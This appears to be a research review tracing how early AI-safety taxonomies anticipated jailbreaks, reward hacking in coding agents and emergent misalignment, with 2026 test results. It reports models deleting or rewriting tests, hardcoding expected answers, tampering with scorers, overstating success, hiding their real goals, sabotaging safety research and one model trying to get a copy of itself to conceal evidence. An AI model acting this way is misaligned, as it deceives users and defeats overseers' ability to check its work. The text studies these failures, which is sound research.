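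Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 that research on attacks focused too heavily on small changes to inputs. They pointed out that malware has to evade the detector but doesn't have to look almost identical to a harmless program. They wanted more work on attacks that people can see and on attacks whose form the defender doesn't know in advance. They also discussed attackers who, like chatbot users, can only submit inputs and read the outputs. But their examples in that passage were systems that detect intruders, malware and copied images, not systems that hold conversations.

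### What the taxonomies said before late 2022

Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that a perfectly friendly AI could become unsafe after deployment because someone fed it false information. He also imagined a "cognitive (meme) virus", which he compared to the way some cults influence people's minds. Both attacks work through what the system is told, which is close to the idea of talking a model out of its rules.

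Yampolskiy's other examples are less like jailbreaks. He expected companies to sell ready-made AI software to which the buyer would "just add goals", making it easy to order a system to do something illegal. Such a system would obey because it had not been trained to refuse, whereas a jailbreak gets a model to comply despite its training to refuse. He considered deliberate harm the most important problem in AI safety, but he was mainly thinking of people who build dangerous systems on purpose.

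In 2016 Amodei and colleagues described another part of the mechanism. They warned that safety checks based on machine learning may fail silently when real inputs differ enough from the training data, and that a language model might produce offensive text while rating it as unproblematic. Refusal training can fail in the same way. In their account, however, unfamiliar inputs appear because the world has changed, not because someone is searching for them. They also mentioned adversarial examples, but as a weakness in learned reward functions that the system being trained might exploit.

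The 2021 list by Hendrycks and colleagues comes closest to describing jailbreaks. They warned that future models "when prompted carefully" might easily produce harmful or illegal content, including instructions for building bombs. As a harmless example of users finding an ability after release, they noted that people discovered they could greatly improve a model's pictures by adding a few words to the request. They also wanted research groups to screen for abilities that included generating illegal content. A jailbreak exposes a hidden ability, and they cautioned that after a developer tries to remove an ability, it may be hard to tell whether it is gone or only hidden.

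Weidinger and colleagues' area for malicious uses gives their 2021 list at least a category match.

| Work | Category match | Mechanism match | Priority match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, 2015 | Yes, under deliberate harm after deployment | Partial: lying to a safe system | Partial: deliberate harm ranked first, but mainly harm by design |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Outside the scope, under "security" and "abuse" | Partial: safety checks that fail on unfamiliar inputs | No: attacks left to other researchers |
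| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Yes, under robustness and monitoring | Close: careful prompting, and abilities that only seem to be gone | Partial: proposed tests for illegal content |

None of these passages describes an ordinary user talking a model out of a rule it was trained to follow. Yampolskiy mentioned deception, and Hendrycks and colleagues mentioned careful prompting, but neither connected these to models trained to refuse requests.

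### Accidents and misuse as separate subjects

Lists of AI hazards may have missed jailbreaks because researchers treated accidents and misuse as separate subjects. Those who study accidents usually assume a well-meaning user and a faulty system, while those who study misuse usually assume a malicious user and a system that works. A jailbreak involves both a malicious or at least mischievous user and a flaw in the training, so each group could reasonably leave it to the other.

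The 2016 list fits this explanation well. Amodei and colleagues covered accidents and gave security and abuse only one line each. A jailbreak doesn't fit entirely under either of those two headings, because it is an attack on the model, which belongs under security, and the attacker may use the result to hurt other people, which belongs under abuse. They did expect useful work where these topics overlapped with accidents.

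The other two lists fit this explanation less well. Yampolskiy's grid had deliberate harm and design mistakes side by side. Hendrycks and colleagues covered attacks, malicious users and unexpected abilities in one paper, and suggested using the same anomaly detectors to warn operators of accidents and to catch new kinds of misuse. Separate headings may have made the connection harder to see, but it was also missed when the subjects appeared in the same document.

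Timing probably explains more, because before 2022 the public had used few language models with much safety training to defeat. The original GPT-3, from 2020, mostly continued whatever text it received. OpenAI didn't make models trained to follow instructions its default for customers until January 2022. Hendrycks and colleagues were describing what future models might do when they wrote about careful prompting.

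The failure was still foreseeable. A model learns from examples when to refuse, and research on image models had shown for years that a determined attacker can find exceptions to decisions learned this way. That inference looks easier now than it would have in 2021, because we now know which passages to combine.

### Public release in 2022 and 2023

An early warning came in March 2016, when Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Users got it to post racist messages, and the company withdrew it within a day. Microsoft said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this particular attack. Tay had little in common with later language models, but the episode showed that some people would try to make a chatbot misbehave for fun.

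Developers were testing for this by 2022, when DeepMind and Anthropic both published studies in which people or other AI models tried to provoke harmful replies from a chatbot. The idea therefore has a priority match outside the taxonomies, dating from shortly before it became widely known.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, with a warning that it would sometimes respond to harmful instructions despite efforts to make it refuse. A million people signed up within five days, and users were soon posting ways around its refusals on social media. In February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group. The company then reported that users could provoke replies in a tone it had not intended in conversations of 15 or more questions, and it capped the length of conversations. When OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, it said that more than 50 experts had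 helped test the model and that the model complied with forbidden requests much less often than its predecessor, but it acknowledged that jailbreaks still existed.

The developers already knew that refusals could fail. Public use showed how many ways there were to make them fail and how little expertise it took. Part of the reason is simply the number of attempts. Suppose a flaw has a one-in-a-million chance of showing up in any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts reveals it is

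1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

For 10,000 attempts by a company's testers, that is about 1%. For a million users who make five attempts each, it is about 99%.

Variety matters too, because real attempts aren't independent. Testers who work for the same company and follow the same instructions are likely to try similar things, so doubling their number may add little. The public included people with different languages, jobs, hobbies and motives, and they weren't following a test plan. Once one person had posted a successful message, thousands of others could also use it, or change it after the developer blocked the original.

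Relying on mass use to find hazards is risky because the people who find a flaw can exploit it before the developer knows about it, and some never report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that even well-meaning researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, although a company that hears of one can usually fix it.

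### How resistant leading models are in 2026

Government testers have kept finding jailbreaks, but against some models the work now takes much longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes universal jailbreaks for every system the institute tested. These jailbreaks work across a range of harmful requests. An expert needed only 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one model, but finding a universal jailbreak for a model released six months later took more than seven hours and required a new method.

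Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers guard against unusually well. The institute found much less progress on other subjects, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak at all. Protection was also weaker for open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. Users can cheaply remove these models' refusals, and the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

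More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The developer's investment in safeguards seemed to matter more.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a similar difference between companies. In July 2026 the research nonprofit ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defined this as a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. The estimate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than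 $300. For Grok 4.5 it was $58 to find universal jailbreaks in every area tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone.

These prices assume an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's software. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The software builds its attacks by recombining known methods, so passing the test is good evidence that a model resists those methods but weak evidence that it would resist one nobody has thought of yet.

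The stronger models have other safeguards besides refusal training. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and can block them. The company sets these to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. As a result, the classifiers sometimes block programmers doing legitimate work.

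The safety margin was at the centre of a dispute in June 2026. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government put export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It later found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration, and concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

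Outside claims can also be hard to settle. Kovacs, a journalist at *SecurityWeek*, reported that Anthropic rejected another researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company said that some of the outputs hadn't come from the model and that the rest contained only public information.

"Jailbreak" is a broad category, much as "pipe break" was in the reactor study, and the industry has no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic and several other companies have begun drafting a scale based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use in an attack, and how easily someone can find it. The Amazon finding was minor on the first of these measures.

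Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on September 1, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which does not rule out less serious ones. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Anthropic still offers the public a version with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

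## Reward hacking in coding agents

Reward hacking is the only one of the four failures that an early list named outright. Amodei and colleagues listed it among five problems in 2016, about nine years before it became a common nuisance for people who use AI agents to write code. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose AI assistant "just casually deleted my test file" when tests failed, instead of fixing the bug. The history of reward hacking is therefore a good guide to how much a correct entry on a list can achieve.

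### The 2016 account of causes and remedies

Amodei and colleagues gave six causes of reward hacking:

- Designers can reward only what a system perceives, which is why their cleaning robot could gain by switching off its vision.
- A complicated system has more bugs for an agent to exploit.
- If a trained model calculates the reward, it may give some odd inputs absurdly high scores.
- A measure that normally accompanies the goal may stop doing so once a system optimizes it hard, an effect known as Goodhart's law. A robot rewarded for using bleach, because cleaning usually takes bleach, might pour it down the drain.
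- Part of the objective can reinforce itself, as when a website shows popular ads in larger type and so makes them more popular.
- Some physical device has to calculate the reward, so an agent with enough reach could tamper with the device.

Real examples of reward hacking were already known when the 2016 list came out. Engineers who used simulated evolution to design a timekeeping circuit had instead got a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Game-playing programs had won by exploiting glitches. Zhong and colleagues describe a case from 1998 in which an evolved program for landing aircraft applied a force so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score. The best-known example came soon after the list, when a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the race.

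Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. They suggested ten remedies and pointed out weaknesses in several. Designers could combine several measures of success, although one bad behaviour might score well on all of them. They could isolate the agent from the system that calculates its reward, but even careful engineering never catches every bug. They could also set "trip wires", deliberate vulnerabilities that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, and stop any agent that exploited one, although a very capable agent might recognize the trap. They thought a full solution would be very difficult and noted that most research on the problem so far had been theoretical.

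### How a test suite becomes the target

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the task, runs a command or edits a file, looks at the result and continues. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers usually train one. They take a software project as it stood at some past date, give the model a description of a bug, and then run tests that the real repair is known to pass. They reward the model if its code passes too. Nobody has to read the code, so a company can repeat this on a huge scale.

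Suppose the task is to write a function that puts a list of numbers in ascending order, and there are three tests:

- [3, 1, 2] should become [1, 2, 3]
- [5, 4] should become [4, 5]
- [2, 2, 1] should become [1, 2, 2]

A coding agent is asked to write a sorting function that will be tested on three lists. It can write a function that sorts any list, or one that recognizes the three test lists, returns the expected answers and leaves every other list unchanged. If it has access to the test file, it can also rewrite the tests so that they accept any output.

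| What the agent does | Score on the three tests | Result for a new list, [9, 7, 8] | Score if the second test wrongly expects [5, 4] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a real sorting function | 3 of 3 | Correct | 2 of 3 |
| Stores the expected answers | 3 of 3 | Wrong | 3 of 3 |
| Rewrites the tests and sorts nothing | 3 of 3 | Wrong | 3 of 3 |

All three approaches earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the honest one. On harder tasks, training can favour the shortcut because it passes more often. If an honest attempt passes one time in ten and a shortcut passes nine times in ten, an agent that tries both equally often is rewarded nine times as often for the shortcut. *Steering RL Training* describes a Qwen model trained in an environment with a loophole. In every run the researchers observed, the model learned to use the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. It then cheated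 79% of the time in evaluation.

Real agents use both of the shortcuts in the table. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Qwen, also describes agents altering the software that runs the tests. Zhong and colleagues found stranger methods, such as returning an object programmed to count as equal to whatever a test compared it with. Other agents wrote a function that counted how often it had run, so that it could give two different answers to the same input.

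### How often coding agents cheat

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was an early attempt to count cases. METR ran OpenAI's o3 on two collections of tasks. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on the broader collection and roughly 30% of runs on a collection of AI research tasks, including every run of one task. When METR asked for a fast program, for example, o3 wrote one that found the answer the scoring software had already worked out and also disabled the timing.

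METR's explanation for the difference was tentative. In the research tasks, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made cheating easier and may have suggested the idea, but those tasks were also harder. The true rates were probably higher, because METR's two detection methods each missed cases that the other caught.

Zhong and colleagues avoided the problem of detection by altering tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, as in the last column of the table. Any agent that passed must therefore have cheated. They told the agents to follow the instructions and to stop and report a faulty test. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set, which used large software projects with a single altered test. It cheated on 2.9% of small, self-contained problems altered in the same way.

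In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) used the same idea on newer models. They wrote 20 small tasks, each with five tests, one of which was wrong. For instance, one task called for a palindrome checker that ignored punctuation, but one of its tests expected the function to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". In 600 attempts by five models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated 86% of the time, Qwen3.7-Plus 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 65%.

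These percentages don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where most tests are right and an honest solution usually exists. Ozer and Nti also gave the agent ambiguous instructions. They told it to follow the specification, but added that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. An agent that satisfied the incorrect test was disobeying one part of its instructions to obey another.

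Gui's tasks did have honest solutions. He gave models 20 difficult repairs from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, and removed every copy of the real fix. Nearly every model still searched for a copy at least once, though rarely on the easier problems. Gui thinks models learned this habit in training environments where someone had left the answer accessible. That would explain why they search when there is nothing to find, but records of an agent's behavior can't establish how it learned that behavior.

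Zhong and colleagues found the opposite, with more cheating on tasks that had been easy in their original form. The two results may be compatible. An easy task may be easier to cheat on when no honest solution exists, because the agent has less code to understand first, while a shortcut is worth more when an honest solution exists but is hard to find.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that had honest solutions and would take a person more than eight hours. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a higher figure from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Cursor's AI auditor judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution in 63% of its successes on a popular benchmark.

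Cheating can make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR expresses ability as a time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider either number reliable. According to R&D World, the system card, a safety document OpenAI published with the model, also described "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

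Commercial coding agents also hack rewards. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code cheating openly on programming problems. Rates in everyday use are harder to find. Rogero reports that the research group Transluce examined records of real coding sessions and found that nearly 2% contained severe cases of an agent overstating its success or weakening a review process. Those behaviours overlap with reward hacking but aren't the same, since an agent can overstate its success without gaming a test.

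Reward hacking can also have consequences outside the test. METR's investigators found that when OpenAI agents attacked another company that summer, the reason agents most often gave for joining was to learn how their evaluation was scored (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### Whether models recognize that users don't want it

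METR asked o3 ten times whether one of the model's plans to cheat fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.

Later studies are also mixed. The three models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's experiment noted the conflict between test and specification in their reasoning 95% of the time, but clearly told the user only 27% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had never chosen a shortcut when the researchers described workplace dilemmas and asked what it would do. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs in which agents cheated. The agents identified the shortcut or questioned their method in 59% of those runs, and in 43% they identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy.

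The lowest figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), which covers cybersecurity tasks. Every model the institute tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. When it asked the models afterwards about any suspicious actions, they described them as wrong less than half the time.

These studies measured different things. Noticing that a test contradicts the instructions is easier than judging that it's wrong to satisfy the test, and a model may do either without telling the user. A direct question about one plan also gives a model more help than a general question about a long session. The evidence shows that models sometimes cheat even when they know what the user wants, but not that a developer can find the cheating by asking the model.

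### What instructions and training changes achieve

General appeals did little for o3. METR added different sentences to a task on which it cheated in 80% of runs.

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Solve the task the way its designer meant | 95% |
| Don't cheat | 80% |
| Don't reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

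METR ran each version only 20 times, so the difference between 70% and 80% is two runs. The table is good evidence that none of the sentences solved the problem, but it doesn't show which was best.

More specific instructions have worked much better. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, seven models made 280 attempts without cheating. A note that a human auditor would review every change had no reliable effect. Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating on small problems from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain any faulty test, but similar guidance on large projects only reduced cheating from 66% to 54%. Instructions that settle a specific conflict seem to help most when the conflict is easy to see, and people can only write them for conflicts they foresee.

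On the large projects, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could end the task by asking for human help. The same option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating but made agents worse at honest work. Read-only access to the tests avoided that drop in performance, but agents could still write code to fit the tests.

Changes in training may do more, and the perfect record of the two Claude models in Ozer and Nti's experiment suggests that a developer's choices matter. The UK AI Security Institute drew a similar conclusion after finding no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating. The obvious change is to have a second AI system monitor the model and penalize cheating. METR warns that this also rewards cheating that the monitor can't detect. Rogero cites an experiment in which models trained this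 way kept cheating but learned to disguise their reasoning. METR prefers to use the monitor to find loopholes and then close them.

In another method, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that it may exploit the loophole. Cheating then doesn't teach the model to disobey, which seems to limit the broader misbehaviour that can develop when a model learns to cheat. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why this works and that the method has known gaps.

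### What the 2016 list did not foresee

Reward hacking passes all three tests. The category matches exactly because Amodei and colleagues had one with that name. The mechanism also matches closely, since editing a test tampers with whatever calculates the reward, and storing three expected answers is an example of Goodhart's law. Amodei and colleagues also gave reward hacking priority by making it one of five problems and proposing experiments.

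They predicted that reward hacking would increase but gave no rate, and they didn't say that companies would sell products that still did it. They also expected more complex agents to do it more, which is still uncertain. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among Claude models, but Rogero cites another benchmark on which more capable models cheated less.

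They also did not discuss a system that can explain what its user wants, acknowledge that its plan does something else, and carry out the plan anyway. METR points out that the boat-racing program did not understand the purpose of a race, so its behaviour could be attributed to a lack of understanding. The 2016 theory gives no reason to expect that systems with a better grasp of language would cheat less, because training reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not the system understands the purpose of the score. But readers would have had to infer this themselves, and it would have been reasonable for them to hope otherwise.

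The largest gap in the 2016 list is that it doesn't describe a habit of cheating that outlasts the reward. Amodei and colleagues described an agent that exploits its own reward, and warned that it would not be inclined to stop. But finished models also cheat, even though they get no reward from METR's tests or a customer's project. METR attributes this to a habit that models learned in training and carry into similar situations. Without such a habit, it is hard to explain why agents searched for answers Gui had removed.

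Developers had heard of the problem. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2016 list, went on to co-found Anthropic, and John Schulman, another co-author, was at OpenAI when it came out. One explanation for the poor preparation is that the problem is as difficult as they thought. METR notes that cheating annoys customers, so companies have a commercial reason to stop it, yet it has persisted in models from several of them.

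Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because some of the measures that helped took little effort, such as making a test file read-only or letting an agent ask for help. *ImpossibleBench* and *BAITBENCH* resemble the trip wires that Amodei and colleagues proposed, but they came out nine and ten years later. Some developers had started similar checks by then. Zhong and colleagues mention that Anthropic's August 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1 included tests with impossible tasks, though it didn't disclose how the company built or scored them.

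The weakness that Amodei and colleagues saw in trip wires is now a practical concern. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that this behaviour was still easy to see. If a later model shows much less of it, developers will have to work out whether the model has stopped cheating or has learned to avoid detection.

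## Emergent misalignment

Unlike reward hacking, emergent misalignment did not appear on any early list. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues found it by accident. Before announcing the result in February 2025, they surveyed other researchers, who had not expected it.

### A model that wrote insecure code

Betley and Evans work at Truthful AI, a nonprofit that studies how language models behave. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) traces their work on emergent misalignment to an earlier project. They had fine-tuned models on risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50, and then asked the models to describe themselves. The models described their own approach as "bold" and "risk-seeking", although the training data never used words like "risk". The team wanted to know whether models would also recognize that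 they had learned to write insecure code, which has flaws that a hacker can exploit.

Researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. Nothing in the examples mentions the flaw. After this training, GPT-4o rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment, meaning how well its values fit human ones, at 40.

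The second score prompted the team to ask the model about things other than code. The model refused to give a recipe for napalm, but when asked for its philosophical thoughts, it said that AIs should rule the world and enslave humans. It also praised Nazis and gave dangerous advice to a user who was just bored.

It gave answers like these 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The refusal over napalm helps distinguish this behavior from a jailbreak. Betley's team also found that their model gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than models trained not to refuse harmful requests.

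The same training affected GPT-3.5 Turbo less, and GPT-4o mini not at all unless the question asked for code. Evans discusses this in a 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. To see what is wrong with the examples, a model has to spot the flaw and realize that the user didn't ask for it and may be fooled. Weaker models may miss part of this. Researchers later produced the effect in weaker models with other data, including bad medical advice, which is perhaps easier to recognize as bad.

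### Secure code and insecure code on request

Betley's team ran two control experiments to find out what in the data caused the misalignment. In one, they kept the users' requests but replaced the insecure code with secure code. The misalignment disappeared, so neither fine-tuning itself nor the subject of programming had caused it.

In the other, the assistant still wrote insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to show students in a computer security class. Most of the misalignment went away. The insecure code alone therefore did not explain the misalignment. It also mattered whether the assistant was harming an unsuspecting user or doing what the user wanted.

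Later work found some misalignment in the second control. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated both controls in *Conditional misalignment*, using GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1. They also found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. They then reworded the questions to resemble the training data, adding that the user was preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on the classroom examples now gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while those trained on secure code stayed near zero. For GPT-4o the classroom figure was only 0.3%, so the exception may depend on the model.

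The same pattern appeared in experiments that added good examples to the bad ones. In one, recipes contained a poisonous ingredient only if they also contained fish or seafood.

| Model and training data | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, questions resembling the bad data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, secure code | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |
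| GPT-4o, 90% undisclosed insecure code and 10% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% ordinary recipes | 0% | 8.7% on one question |

The question in the last row came from a user who was bored on a fishing trip. The same model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip. A developer who ran only the standard questions would have passed this model, and few testers would think to include questions that mention fish.

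### A bad character as the simplest fit

Evans doesn't claim to have a full explanation. In the account he finds plausible, a chatbot is a language model playing a character, normally a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning on insecure code changes the character into one who would write such code. That character could be kind and honest except when writing Python, or malicious in general. The text that models learn from has many generally malicious characters and hardly any of the other kind, so a generally malicious character is the more probable fit.

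The argument is easy to put in the form of Bayes' theorem. Let B be a generally bad character, N a narrowly bad one and D the training data. Then

P(B | D) / P(N | D) = [P(B) / P(N)] × [P(D | B) / P(D | N)]

Both characters would write the insecure code, so the last factor is about 1 and the data barely change the odds between them. If the generally bad character was nine times as probable beforehand, it is still about nine times as probable after 6,000 examples. Now suppose that a helpful character leaves an undisclosed flaw in 1% of its answers and a bad character does so in 90%. Each example then multiplies the odds against the helpful character by 90. But if the user has asked for a flaw, a helpful character would supply one too, so the odds hardly move, which fits the classroom control.

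These numbers are invented, and a model in training doesn't literally do this calculation. Evans also points out that neural networks can learn very specific, almost memorized behaviour, so the narrow outcome was possible. There is some direct evidence that the broad outcome is easier to learn. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* cites a study in which a generally misaligned model consistently fitted narrow bad data better than a narrowly misaligned one.

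The account also applies when the training data contains nothing malicious. Evans's team trained a model to use outdated 19th-century names when answering questions about birds. The model started to act as if it lived in that century, and might name the electric telegraph as a recent invention. On this account, the reason is that a Victorian is a simpler character than a modern person who uses old-fashioned words only for birds. The team found this effect by accident too, and some models don't show it.

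### Persona features inside the model

OpenAI's researchers looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) began by showing that training on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects produced broad misalignment, as insecure code had, but training on correct answers didn't.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into a large number of features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features they picked 1,000 by how much their activity had risen after the bad training. To test whether a feature caused the misbehaviour or merely accompanied it, they changed the activity directly:

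h′ = h + αd

Here h is the activity in one layer of the model, d is the direction that represents the feature, and α sets how strongly to add the feature or, if α is negative, to remove it.

Ten features had especially strong effects. The strongest responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the ordinary GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Some of the other features related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers, and some of the models mentioned in their written reasoning that they were adopting a "bad boy persona".

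This is good evidence that character-like features help to control the behaviour. Different bad data produced different mixtures of features and of misbehaviour, which doesn't support the idea that a single feature controls all of it. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that other features had also become less active, and that restoring some of them could realign the model.

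Wang and colleagues found about as much emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. This counts against another theory that was popular when the original result came out, which was that training GPT-4o to do one thing its safety training had taught it to avoid had reversed the rest of what it had been taught to avoid.

It is less clear where the characters come from. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. This made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned, and in one model boosting a single feature raised the rate to 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the influential features and found stories about villains and domination, as the character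 account predicts. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents didn't reliably produce the effect, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that an AI had written from the same material did. Training on text about villains may matter less at this stage than training on answers a villain would give, although Vetter and colleagues can't rule out that something in the AI's phrasing is responsible.

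Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the influence of earlier training by building small models from scratch. Adding text about AIs that behave badly raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on questions related to that text, but had no effect on a separate set of questions. Adding text about AIs that behave well cut the rate from 45% to 9%, and also lowered it on the separate set. Text about AI in the training data evidently affects how the resulting assistant behaves, but the harmful effect was modest here, and the experiment didn't involve fine-tuning on a narrow fault.

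### Misalignment from learned cheating

Although no company would deliberately train its product on 6,000 hidden security flaws, companies do train models on coding tasks with loopholes. A model that learns to exploit those loopholes is also learning a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

In November 2025 a team of 21 people, including researchers at Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research, published a study in which, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, they gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. According to the paper, as quoted by CyberScoop, the model "unsurprisingly" learned to cheat pervasively and "surprisingly" also became misaligned in other ways.

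Evans describes some of those other ways. When asked about its goals, the model reasoned privately that it wanted as much reward as possible, that people wouldn't like this, and that it should say something more acceptable. It then told the user it wanted to be a helpful and harmless assistant. When the researchers had it work on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. The hints make the set-up less natural than an ordinary training run, but it is far closer to one than the insecure-code experiment was.

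Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got a milder result. Models they trained to cheat on real coding tasks scored zero on the team's test for broad misalignment, but deceived people and undermined oversight more than they had before the training. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment clearly rose when models began to cheat, but not in training runs where they never learned to cheat.

*Shallow Beliefs* also reports a result that is hard to explain on the character account. If cheating makes a model misaligned because the model regards cheating as bad, then persuading it beforehand that cheating is acceptable should protect it. Training on invented documents instilled that belief, which held up under hostile questioning and debate, but it didn't prevent the misalignment. Inoculation prompting, which permits the cheating during training, worked much better. The model's stated opinion of cheating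 evidently doesn't determine whether it becomes misaligned, and nobody has convincingly explained the actual cause.

A later Anthropic study, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026), shows that the misalignment need not be broad in the same way. Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large model in many environments they knew to be exploitable. The model behaved very badly when there was a grader to satisfy but seemed aligned when there wasn't. It was apparently pursuing high scores rather than trying to do harm. Ordinary alignment tests would mostly have missed this because they seldom give a model a score it would want to cheat for.

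### Unintended misalignment in helpful-only models

AI companies also train "helpful-only" models to comply with every request, including harmful ones. They keep these models for internal use, mainly to measure how dangerous a model's abilities would be without safeguards. Evans says that some of Anthropic's helpful-only models were somewhat misaligned, which the company had neither intended nor realized.

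These results are less dramatic than the insecure-code results. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports tests on helpful-only versions of three Claude models. Sonnet 4 sometimes gave misaligned answers, mostly wishing for fewer restrictions so it could help users better. The study doesn't report the same problem in Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5. Both had other faults, though, and Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests. Jinx, a helpful-only model that other developers made from an open-weight Qwen model, was much worse and wished for world domination.

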